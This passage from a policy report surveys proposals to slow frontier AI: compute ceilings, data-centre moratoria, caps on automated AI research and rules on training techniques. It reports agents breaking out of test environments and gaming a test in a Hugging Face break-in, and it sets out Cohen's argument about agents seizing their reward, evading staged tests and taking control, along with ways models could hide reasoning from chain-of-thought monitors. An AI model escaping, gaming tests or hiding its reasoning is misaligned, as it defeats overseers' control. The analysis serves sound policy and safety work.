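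The next step is to find the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility if necessary, and register the number, type and location of its chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, while inspectors checked for illegal training. The agreement would also restrict research that would make training more efficient.

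The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits but leave the details open:

- researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have solved problems successfully for years
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous models
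- an internationally monitored project is ready to continue development with caution

This could take decades. Other researchers think a pause of a few years might be enough if AI systems did much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work for a sufficiently cautious developer, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble because the first systems able to do the research may not be trustworthy or able to solve the hardest problems.

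A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with joint declarations and information exchanges between the United States and China.

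### Why the cluster limit and the training limit go together

A cluster's size determines how long it takes to reach a given limit:

**time = training limit ÷ (number of chips × useful speed per chip)**

Suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, about 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them, the largest cluster that could stay unregistered, would together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

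- 10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or 5 years

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

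Without the register, the owner of 1,000 hidden chips could break the training limit within a month. The register would let inspectors know where the large clusters were, but the owners could train whatever they liked if there were no training limit. With both rules, anyone who wants to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP must either use a registered cluster, where inspectors could notice, or spend years training on a cluster too small to require registration.

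Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP may take less than five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, and chips running at half their peak speed. On those assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Two years is still a long time to spend on a single run, but an unregistered cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP much sooner, in six months at the slower speed or about ten weeks at the faster one.

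Several small clusters could also work together over the internet. Ten groups of 16 chips would cut the time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP from five years to six months if communicating over the internet didn't slow them down. The agreement treats chips that share a job as one cluster, so this would be illegal without registration, but someone would have to detect it. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to research at Google DeepMind that spread training across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them.

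### Variants without a fixed ceiling

#### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that requires oversight above a compute threshold and allows a pause only if a model proves too dangerous. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and could add other measures. The institutes would examine a model's inner workings at intervals during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to make the developer stop. Other auditors would check each company's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much compute their customers used. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective.

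Up to that point, the treaty resembles EU law with closer inspection. If the institutes could recognise harmless models, developers could make those models as large as they wanted, and the treaty would restrict development much less than a ceiling would. But Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but require a pause when the institutes determine that it does. Many tests will produce worrying signs but no proof, which meets neither standard. If training stops in such cases, the treaty would act as a ceiling for any model that testers do not understand, whereas if training continues, the treaty's protection would depend on how well the tests detect danger.

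A national institute might also hesitate to stop its own country's leading company. The paper discusses mutual recognition of test results, which would spread the work but not remove that conflict of interest. Under the MIRI agreement, either of the two rival governments can refuse a supervised run. This makes leniency towards a domestic company less likely, but it also lets each country obstruct the other's companies for commercial reasons.

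#### A halt to new data centres

On 25 March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres but sets no limit in FLOP. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, as AI hardware often requires.

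The halt would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met several conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers shared in the economic gains, and include policies to prevent AI from displacing them. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that local communities could reject them. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to move construction abroad.

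The halt is a much less precise way to limit training. Companies could still use their existing data centres for runs of any size. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a 20-megawatt site could power about 20,000. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip, they would take about five months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the state laws. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 95 times the power of such a site. The halt would also restrict inference, including for uses nobody considers dangerous, but a building site is far easier to check than a training run. The conditions for ending the halt suggest that the bill aims to protect jobs, electricity customers and the environment as well as to slow AI research.

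### Objections to a ceiling

#### The ceiling has to keep falling

A fixed ceiling would weaken as training became more efficient. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supports an agreement based on a compute limit but accepts that the limit alone would not halt AI progress, even if set below what developers commonly use.

If the ceiling is lowered, the cluster limit must also fall for an unregistered cluster to still need five years to reach the ceiling. Suppose that the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by two-thirds each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, and that the ceiling falls with it. The cluster limit would then have to drop from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to fewer than 2 after two years. If efficiency improved ninefold a year, as it might at the pace METR estimated for 2026, the limit would have to drop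 below 2 after one year. At that limit, inspectors would be searching for single machines in ordinary offices. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the part of enforcement most likely to fail first as the limit drops.

Regular reviews can keep the ceiling up to date. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it whenever a model matched earlier results on a broad set of capability tests with less compute. But reviews do not make small clusters easier to find, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training. They doubt that any system short of a draconian one could last more than a few years without such restrictions. They also worry about sudden advances like the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Making a ceiling last therefore requires control over what researchers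 may study, which is a much larger demand than a limit on hardware.

#### Many models already exceed it

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, took nearly 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti's treaty would require states to ban the possession and use of such models as well as their development, but no government could recall every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models and relies on the limit of 10²³ FLOP to prevent large improvements to them.

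That limit allows a good deal of further training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so the usual formula gives:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 340 billion tokens

Reinforcement learning takes about 10 operations per active parameter for each token instead of 6, so the limit allows about 200 billion tokens. That is certainly enough to remove a model's safeguards and probably enough to teach it new skills, though much of this training would need the inspectors' approval.

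The greater difficulty is that existing models have become more capable since MIRI wrote its draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. By October 2026, METR estimated that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic. The agreement would still forbid such research, whether people or AI systems did it. But inspectors would have to know what a running model was working on, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder than detecting the training of a new one. They warned that waiting would weaken the agreement for this reason.

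#### It would catch useful research

A limit in FLOP applies equally to a general-purpose assistant and a model that forecasts the weather. On the same assumptions about chip speed and rent as before, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which many companies and some universities can afford. A ceiling at that level would therefore affect far more organizations than the handful of companies at the frontier.

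Scher and colleagues reply that most of AI's present benefits would remain, because people could still use existing models and build applications with them. The technical body could also exempt safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, from the ceiling. Exemptions would help, but officials would have to decide whether a large "medical" model was really a general one trained on some extra medical text, and a compute limit was supposed to avoid such judgements about capability. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would restrict almost no ordinary research, but it would also have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

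#### Stockpiled chips could cause a burst of progress

A ceiling limits how much compute goes into one model, while the number of chips in the world can keep growing. If a ceiling held training runs at their present size for three years while the world's AI compute grew 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning project, developers could train with about 69 times (4.1³) as much compute as soon as the ceiling ended. They might make that jump in a single run, whereas without the ceiling they would probably have made it in several steps and could have studied the models in between. The world would gain three years to prepare but could lose the warnings from those intermediate models.

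Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger training runs, so 69 is likely too high. But about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference, and demand for inference would continue. Many chips used for inference can also train models.

Under the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council could limit annual chip production to what is needed for replacements and modest growth. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a stockpile would also lose value quickly. The production limit would slow the build-up of chips but would not remove those that already exist. At the speeds in the table above, 100,000 existing H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, in 29 days. A regulator would therefore have to raise a low ceiling gradually even if chip production had stopped.

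Finke envisages such gradual increases, each after the parties have met an agreed condition. He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A burst is more likely under this plan than under the MIRI agreement, because developers would know the date on which the limit might disappear. Finke recognises that they could prepare before then, and that the agreement might need additional limits to prevent this. An open-ended agreement gives developers no date to plan for, but governments may be less willing to sign one.

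The objection is much weaker against Sanders's bill, since a halt to construction also stops most of the stockpiling. Companies would have to build data centres before they could expand. Finke cites build times of 4 months for the fastest large AI data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale.

A burst could also come early if a country left the agreement while it still had its chips. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. MIRI's 12 months' notice is meant to give inspectors time to remove or disable the departing country's hardware, but a government determined to race ahead could refuse to let them in. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but left them out of the draft. They also considered destroying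 the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of the models they already use.

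## Limits on using AI to develop more capable AI

A ceiling on training compute does not stop AI companies from using their existing models for research on better ones, which they increasingly do. Some proposals would directly limit how much compute companies can use this way, and others would temporarily keep a company's newest models out of such research. None is in force. California's plan is the closest to becoming law, but the state's next governor has not endorsed its limits on research.

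### What counts as automated AI research

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering done by AI systems. It could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with little human input. A company can automate much of its research without reaching that point, for example if people still choose the research questions.

Politicians and journalists use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. The Governor of California uses it for a scenario where a model can design its successor without human input. Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* defines it more loosely, as an AI system's ability to contribute significantly to its own progress. Recursive self-improvement in this looser sense has probably begun, since METR estimates that AI's contribution explains most of the recent acceleration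 at Anthropic. People still direct that work, so it does not meet the governor's definition.

Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wants to "ban self-improving AI". His ban would stop much of the daily work at the leading AI companies under the looser definition, but nothing they are known to do now under the governor's definition.

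Some cases are hard to classify even with clear definitions:

| Case | Automated AI research? | Recursive self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant fixes a training script for an engineer | Yes, but a tiny piece of it | No |
| An agent runs experiments that a person chose | Yes | Not under the governor's definition, possibly under the looser one |
| An agent chooses the experiments, runs them and decides what to try next | Yes | Yes under the looser definition, but under the governor's only if people contribute nothing to the new model |

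A rule that limits the compute used for automated AI research has to define which operations count. A coding assistant uses very little compute to fix a script, but the script may then run on thousands of chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. Running its research agents takes 4 units, experiments that the agents chose take 8, and experiments that people chose and agents ran take 20. The company uses 4% of its compute for automated research if the law counts only the agents, 12% if it adds the experiments they chose, and 32% if it also adds the experiments people chose. Under a 10% cap, the company would comply by the first count, but its share would be more than three times the cap by the last.

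Counting only the experiments that agents chose would focus the rule on the work with the least human control. But a company could have an employee approve an agent's list of 200 experiments and then say that a person chose them.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an October securities filing, the company said that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. The code figure is weaker evidence of automated research, because an engineer can decide exactly what a program should do and have a model write the code.

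*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code. Researchers chose these tasks, so the results resemble the second case in the table more than the third.

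In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested something closer to the third case. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. The test covered only one problem, and a model might do better on another.

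AI has outperformed human researchers on at least one open-ended problem. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent about the same time, five to seven days, on an unsolved question in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%.

Sceptics think the companies exaggerate. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accuses them of jumping on a "hype train". Another critic in the article says more AI-written code shows only that the technology is helpful. This is a fair response to the 90% figure, but METR's estimate is harder to dismiss because it is based on how fast capabilities grow.

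Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated vary widely. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as the summer of 2027. IFP also notes that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, for example if useful data runs short.

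### California's plan

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several test environments, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the ideas, including a "kill switch", came from SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. His administration released the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the emergency services office and four outside experts.

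According to Wiblin, AI companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. However, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign wants legislators to impose one now because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

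The quarterly reports would be useful even if the state never imposed a cap. Anthropic publishes the share of research that Claude leads, and OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed, so nobody can compare the two. Reports based on a common definition would show which company was automating faster and whether the pace was changing.

The plan's safety standards and independent testing would also help the state enforce a cap. The evaluators would hold state licences and give regulators their unredacted findings. Companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could make that proof a condition of developing further models. CalMatters reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. They would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, which would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. In an emergency,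 the state could order a company to shut down a model.

#### Progress towards a law

These are recommendations, which only the Legislature can turn into law. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that he expected the next administration to "land that plane" too, but five or six months later.

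On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that he also planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passed. The new Legislature is due to be sworn in on 7 December, so as of 5 December it had not voted on any of the bills.

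Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority, but as Wiblin noticed, he did not mention the cap on automated research. He has neither rejected the cap nor committed to it.

Senator Josh Becker has proposed a different kind of allocation rule. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes a Frontier AI Safety Act that would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have it independently verified. A minimum for safety does not by itself limit automated research, because a company could comply by expanding both.

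When a law takes effect may matter as much as its content. Wiblin expects a law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 to take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold slightly more than two-thirds, so a few dissenters could force them to weaken the bill. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority. Wolffe writes that it could take effect immediately, while Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends.

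#### Likely court challenges

Wiblin expects companies to challenge the rules on three constitutional grounds: free speech, California's reach beyond its borders, and due process.

A company might argue that forcing it to publish information about its research violates its right to free speech. This argument is stronger against the reports than against the cap, which regulates what a company does with its chips. It would probably be weaker if the reports went to the regulator in confidence.

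The cap is more vulnerable to the objection that California would be regulating activity outside its borders, because it could apply to a data centre in Texas whose owner does business in California. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. But that law covered pork sold in California, while a cap would cover research done elsewhere on models that Californians might never use.

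Due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away, is mainly a concern for the shutdown power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect before a judge reviewed it, though the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. The state would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. These limits should make the power easier to defend. A cap set in advance is less of a problem because companies could be heard before it took effect.

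### The AI Futures Project's options

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published four options for slowing AI development in the United States. They had spent about a week on the options and called them tentative. They would start with the simplest and move towards better ones that are harder to carry out.

#### A pause

The simplest option is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Any training run would then break the rule, so inspectors would not have to judge what a run was for.

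In August the group saw a pause as a stopgap. By 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

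#### Minimum shares of compute

The next option sets two minimums. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. For a company with 100 units of compute, this leaves:

100 − 70 − 25 = 5 units

Those 5 units have to cover pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments, research agents and any safety work the company keeps secret. Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, or 50 units in this example. Research to make models more capable would therefore lose around nine-tenths of its compute.

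Progress would probably slow by less than that, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of this choice, assumes in its main scenario that the speed of research rises with the square root of its compute:

**new speed ÷ old speed = √(new research compute ÷ old research compute)**

If research speed is assumed to grow with the square root of compute, halving the compute cuts the speed to 71% of what it was, and reducing compute from 50 units to 5 cuts it to 32%. If speed were instead proportional to compute, the reduction from 50 units to 5 would cut it to 10%.

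The effect would also weaken over time. If a company's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning project for the world, 5% of its compute in about 20 months will equal 50% of its compute today. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimums.

The requirement to serve customers would affect companies very differently. Gan reports that one frontier company, according to its 2026 accounts, spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers. It would have to raise that share to about 2.6 times its current level, which it might manage if demand is strong enough. A company with excellent researchers but few customers would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

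In Gan's model, compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it also delays better products and means people live longer with models that are already dangerous. In the baseline scenario, where capability research starts with 50% of the compute, taking it from customers results in a smaller loss if they can use all the compute freed when that research is finished. Taking it from capability research results in a smaller loss when that research uses more than about 64% of the compute, as it may at the company with the 73% figure.

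Lifland and colleagues take all compute away from capability research and give customers more. This makes sense if the main aim is to slow development, because serving customers uses chips that would otherwise train new models.

#### Only older models

A rule could instead limit which models a company uses for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. They recommend this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

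Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei suggested that a law require 60 to 90 days. The philosophical objection to waiting periods is that they only postpone the danger, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too short even to do that.

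Häggström assumes that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Older models could continue the research during each wait, so the delay per generation is at most the waiting period:

| Waiting period | Maximum delay over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 84 days |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's suggestion for a law) | 12 to 18 months |
| 9 months (Lifland and colleagues) | 4.5 years |

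Two weeks is still longer than Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, and it gives the company time to find problems. But a delay of at most 84 days would do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

An auditor could check a model's age more easily than how a company divides its compute. But many companies keep training a model after its first release, so a law would have to specify whether each update restarts the waiting period. If updates did not restart it, a company could keep improving an old model and use it for research without waiting.

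#### A maximum level of risk

Lifland and colleagues think the best system, if governments could run it well, would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and a company might have to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. It could then choose a safer training method that was ten times less efficient, or move faster when it had strong evidence of safety, whereas a rule on compute shares would reward neither choice.

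One per cent a month is a lot of risk if it continues:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% in a year

Nobody can measure such a probability directly, and two competent assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. The limit would then depend mostly on who did the assessment. Assessors would also have to work out when a company was using AI for AI research, so this option still faces the problem of defining that use.

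### Waiting for a risk threshold

IFP proposed a conditional version in August 2026. The government would decide which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or making society better able to withstand harm.

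In the example with 100 units, the company could keep using 50 for research and training until it crossed a threshold. It would then move some of those units, taking them only from the dangerous activities. IFP thinks that under such a system AI could still improve much faster than it does today. California's plan similarly starts with reports and adds limits later, but its limit would be a legal cap, whereas IFP talks about incentives.

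IFP favours policies that do little harm if the danger never appears, do not disadvantage cautious companies, and avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse. It fears that a government without a plan would respond to a crisis with something worse, such as a broad ban on data centres. Its immediate recommendations are mostly preparatory and include a federal law on transparency about automated research and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models.

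The proposal does not say where the thresholds should be, which is the hardest part. It also relies on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed one. Wiblin thinks progress might speed up to between 2 and 20 times today's pace once AI does nearly all the research. At 10 times today's pace, 30 months' worth of current progress would happen between quarterly reports. By then, a conditional rule would need much more frequent measurements and a response agreed beforehand.

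In August, IFP described the evidence that automation was speeding up AI progress as limited. If METR's November estimate is right, the leading companies may already have passed some reasonable thresholds. Epoch AI's test points the other way, since models that cannot invent a good training method still need people for an important part of the work. California's combination of immediate reports and a cap held in reserve fits this mixed evidence fairly well, if the state can act within weeks.

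### Problems with the rules

#### Companies can relabel the work

If a law limits one category of work, companies have a reason to classify their work as something else. A company could describe an experiment on more efficient training as a safety test. It could also sell access to its models to a friendly start-up that does AI research, and count the start-up as an outside customer.

To avoid disputes over what counts as safety research, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. A company that hid a valuable training method in its safety budget would then have to share it with competitors. This is a good deterrent, but if a safety project does produce a better training method, every developer gets it, including those in countries without any limits. Exceptions for dangerous results would reduce this risk, but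 companies could use them to hide training methods again.

Publication would not help with the 70% for customers, because companies cannot publish their customers' private requests. Auditors would need to know who the large customers were and roughly what they were doing. Whoever drafts California's law will face the same difficulty in defining AI research for the quarterly reports.

#### A fixed share is not a fixed speed

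If a rule caps automated research at 10% of a company's compute, the company can still do four times as much of it by quadrupling its total compute. Better models increase the amount further, because they do more research with each unit of compute.

Gan's main scenario shows how large the combined effect could be. Over 18 months at full speed, compute grows eightfold, and the models at the end do research ten times as fast with the same compute. With an unchanged share, research speeds up by:

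10 × √8 ≈ 28 times

To bring research back to its original speed at that point, a regulator would have to cut its share of compute by a factor of 800 (10² × 8), from 50% to about 0.06%. The factors of 10² and 8 assume a very fast takeoff and may be far too high. Slower growth would require a smaller cut, but research would still speed up under any fixed share. A regulator could instead reduce the share over time or limit the total compute for automated research. Either way, it would need to measure AI capability to know how strict the limit should be.

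#### Safety research uses the same tools

AI agents can also do safety research, as Anthropic's experiment with an unsolved safety problem showed. A cap on all AI research by AI systems would slow that work and might leave people with fewer ways to control the models they already have. Exempting safety research would help safety researchers, but companies could then get around the cap by labeling other work as safety research.

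Work correctly labeled as safety research can still make models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular products. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by committing to a constant division of compute before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. If it does, each unit of safety compute makes dangerous abilities safer but also brings them closer, so the regulator may have chosen the wrong division.

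## Rules on training techniques and training data

A developer can obey every limit on compute and still train a model in a dangerous way or on dangerous material, so some existing and proposed rules cover training methods and data. The rules in force all concern data. The EU bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, China limits unlawful content in training data, and US regulators have made companies delete models built on data the companies had no right to use. Proposed rules on techniques would restrict agents trained for long-term goals, methods that make a model's reasoning unreadable, and research that makes training more efficient.

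### Agents trained to pursue long-term goals

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to earn reward far into the future.

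Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast:

1. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that bring high reward, and the agent has to work out from experience what those actions are.
2. A capable agent will consider the possibility that it could get high reward by taking over the process that delivers it, such as the computer that records its score. If trying this out is cheap, it will try.
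3. An agent in control of that process can give itself the maximum reward for as long as nobody interrupts it.
4. The chance of an interruption never falls quite to zero, so the agent always has a reason to spend more energy and resources on reducing it.
5. If the agent is able to take control away from people, it will therefore probably do so.

Cohen argues that safety tests don't solve the problem. Testers cannot give an agent a real opportunity to escape, because it might succeed, so they have to stage a fake one. An agent that recognises the fake has a strong incentive to behave well until the test is over. Cohen warns that such tests could work for years and then fail with the first agent able to recognise them.

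The argument applies only if an agent keeps pursuing reward itself, and it does not show which agents developers will build. Cohen admits that many people would refuse a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and that nobody knows enough about the brain to explain why. A trained model might likewise end up with goals other than its reward. The Hugging Face break-in looks a little like step 2, since OpenAI's agents tried to get the solutions to a test instead of solving it. But it is not evidence for steps 3 to 5, which concern agents that try to keep people from interfering.

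To enforce the ban, a regulator would write the definition into law and combine it with a proxy for capability. Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating the resources and training needed to produce those abilities. He accepts compute as a crude proxy but says only that the safe level might be 10 to the "20 something" or "30 something" FLOP. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. Inspectors would need to see the training code as well as the chips, because the same architecture can learn to imitate people or to maximise a reward.

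Cohen would exempt models that purely imitate people, since an excellent imitation of a person acts about as competently as a person. In 2024 he called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" that owed most of their strength to imitating human text, with rather weak reinforcement learning on top. The exemption is much less useful now, because reinforcement learning accounts for most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, and companies train agents to finish long tasks on their own. Many of the coding agents that businesses use in 2026 arguably fit the definition, as does software that plans a year of deliveries for a fleet of lorries. These products would be legal only if they were not "sufficiently capable", so the ban's scope would depend almost entirely on the capability proxy. Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems, and hopes that better research will narrow it.

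He has also designed an agent that avoids the problem. It works with a person in a sealed room, and its task ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect its reward. Such an agent would be safer but less useful to a business, because it could not interact with the outside world while it worked.

Other researchers would regulate how an agent behaves instead of how it learned. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that compute is a poor measure for agents whose abilities come mainly from computation at inference. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure and limit agency itself, which they treat as separate from intelligence. Inspectors could observe a running agent more easily than interpret its training code. However, after training, an operator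 can still change how long an agent works unattended, so a limit on autonomy is largely a rule on use. Such a limit would also allow the finished agent to exist, which Cohen wants to prevent.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a model's chain of thought is worth monitoring. In a Transformer, information moves upwards through a fixed number of layers. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again, so any long enough piece of reasoning has to pass through the text. Models also learn from human writing, so by default they use words roughly as people do.

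According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI said its monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. Investigators later relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

Training can spoil this in two main ways. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Developers can also choose an architecture that does more of its reasoning without writing. In a looped Transformer, the model passes its results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. A simplified count of the layers it can use between one written token and the next is:

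**depth = L + (r − 1) × b**

Here L is the number of layers, b is the number of layers in the looped block and r is the number of passes through it. An ordinary model with 80 layers has a depth of 80. If it runs a block of 40 of those layers six times, the depth rises to 80 + 5 × 40 = 280, and the extra steps produce no text for a monitor to read.

#### From voluntary norms to a rule

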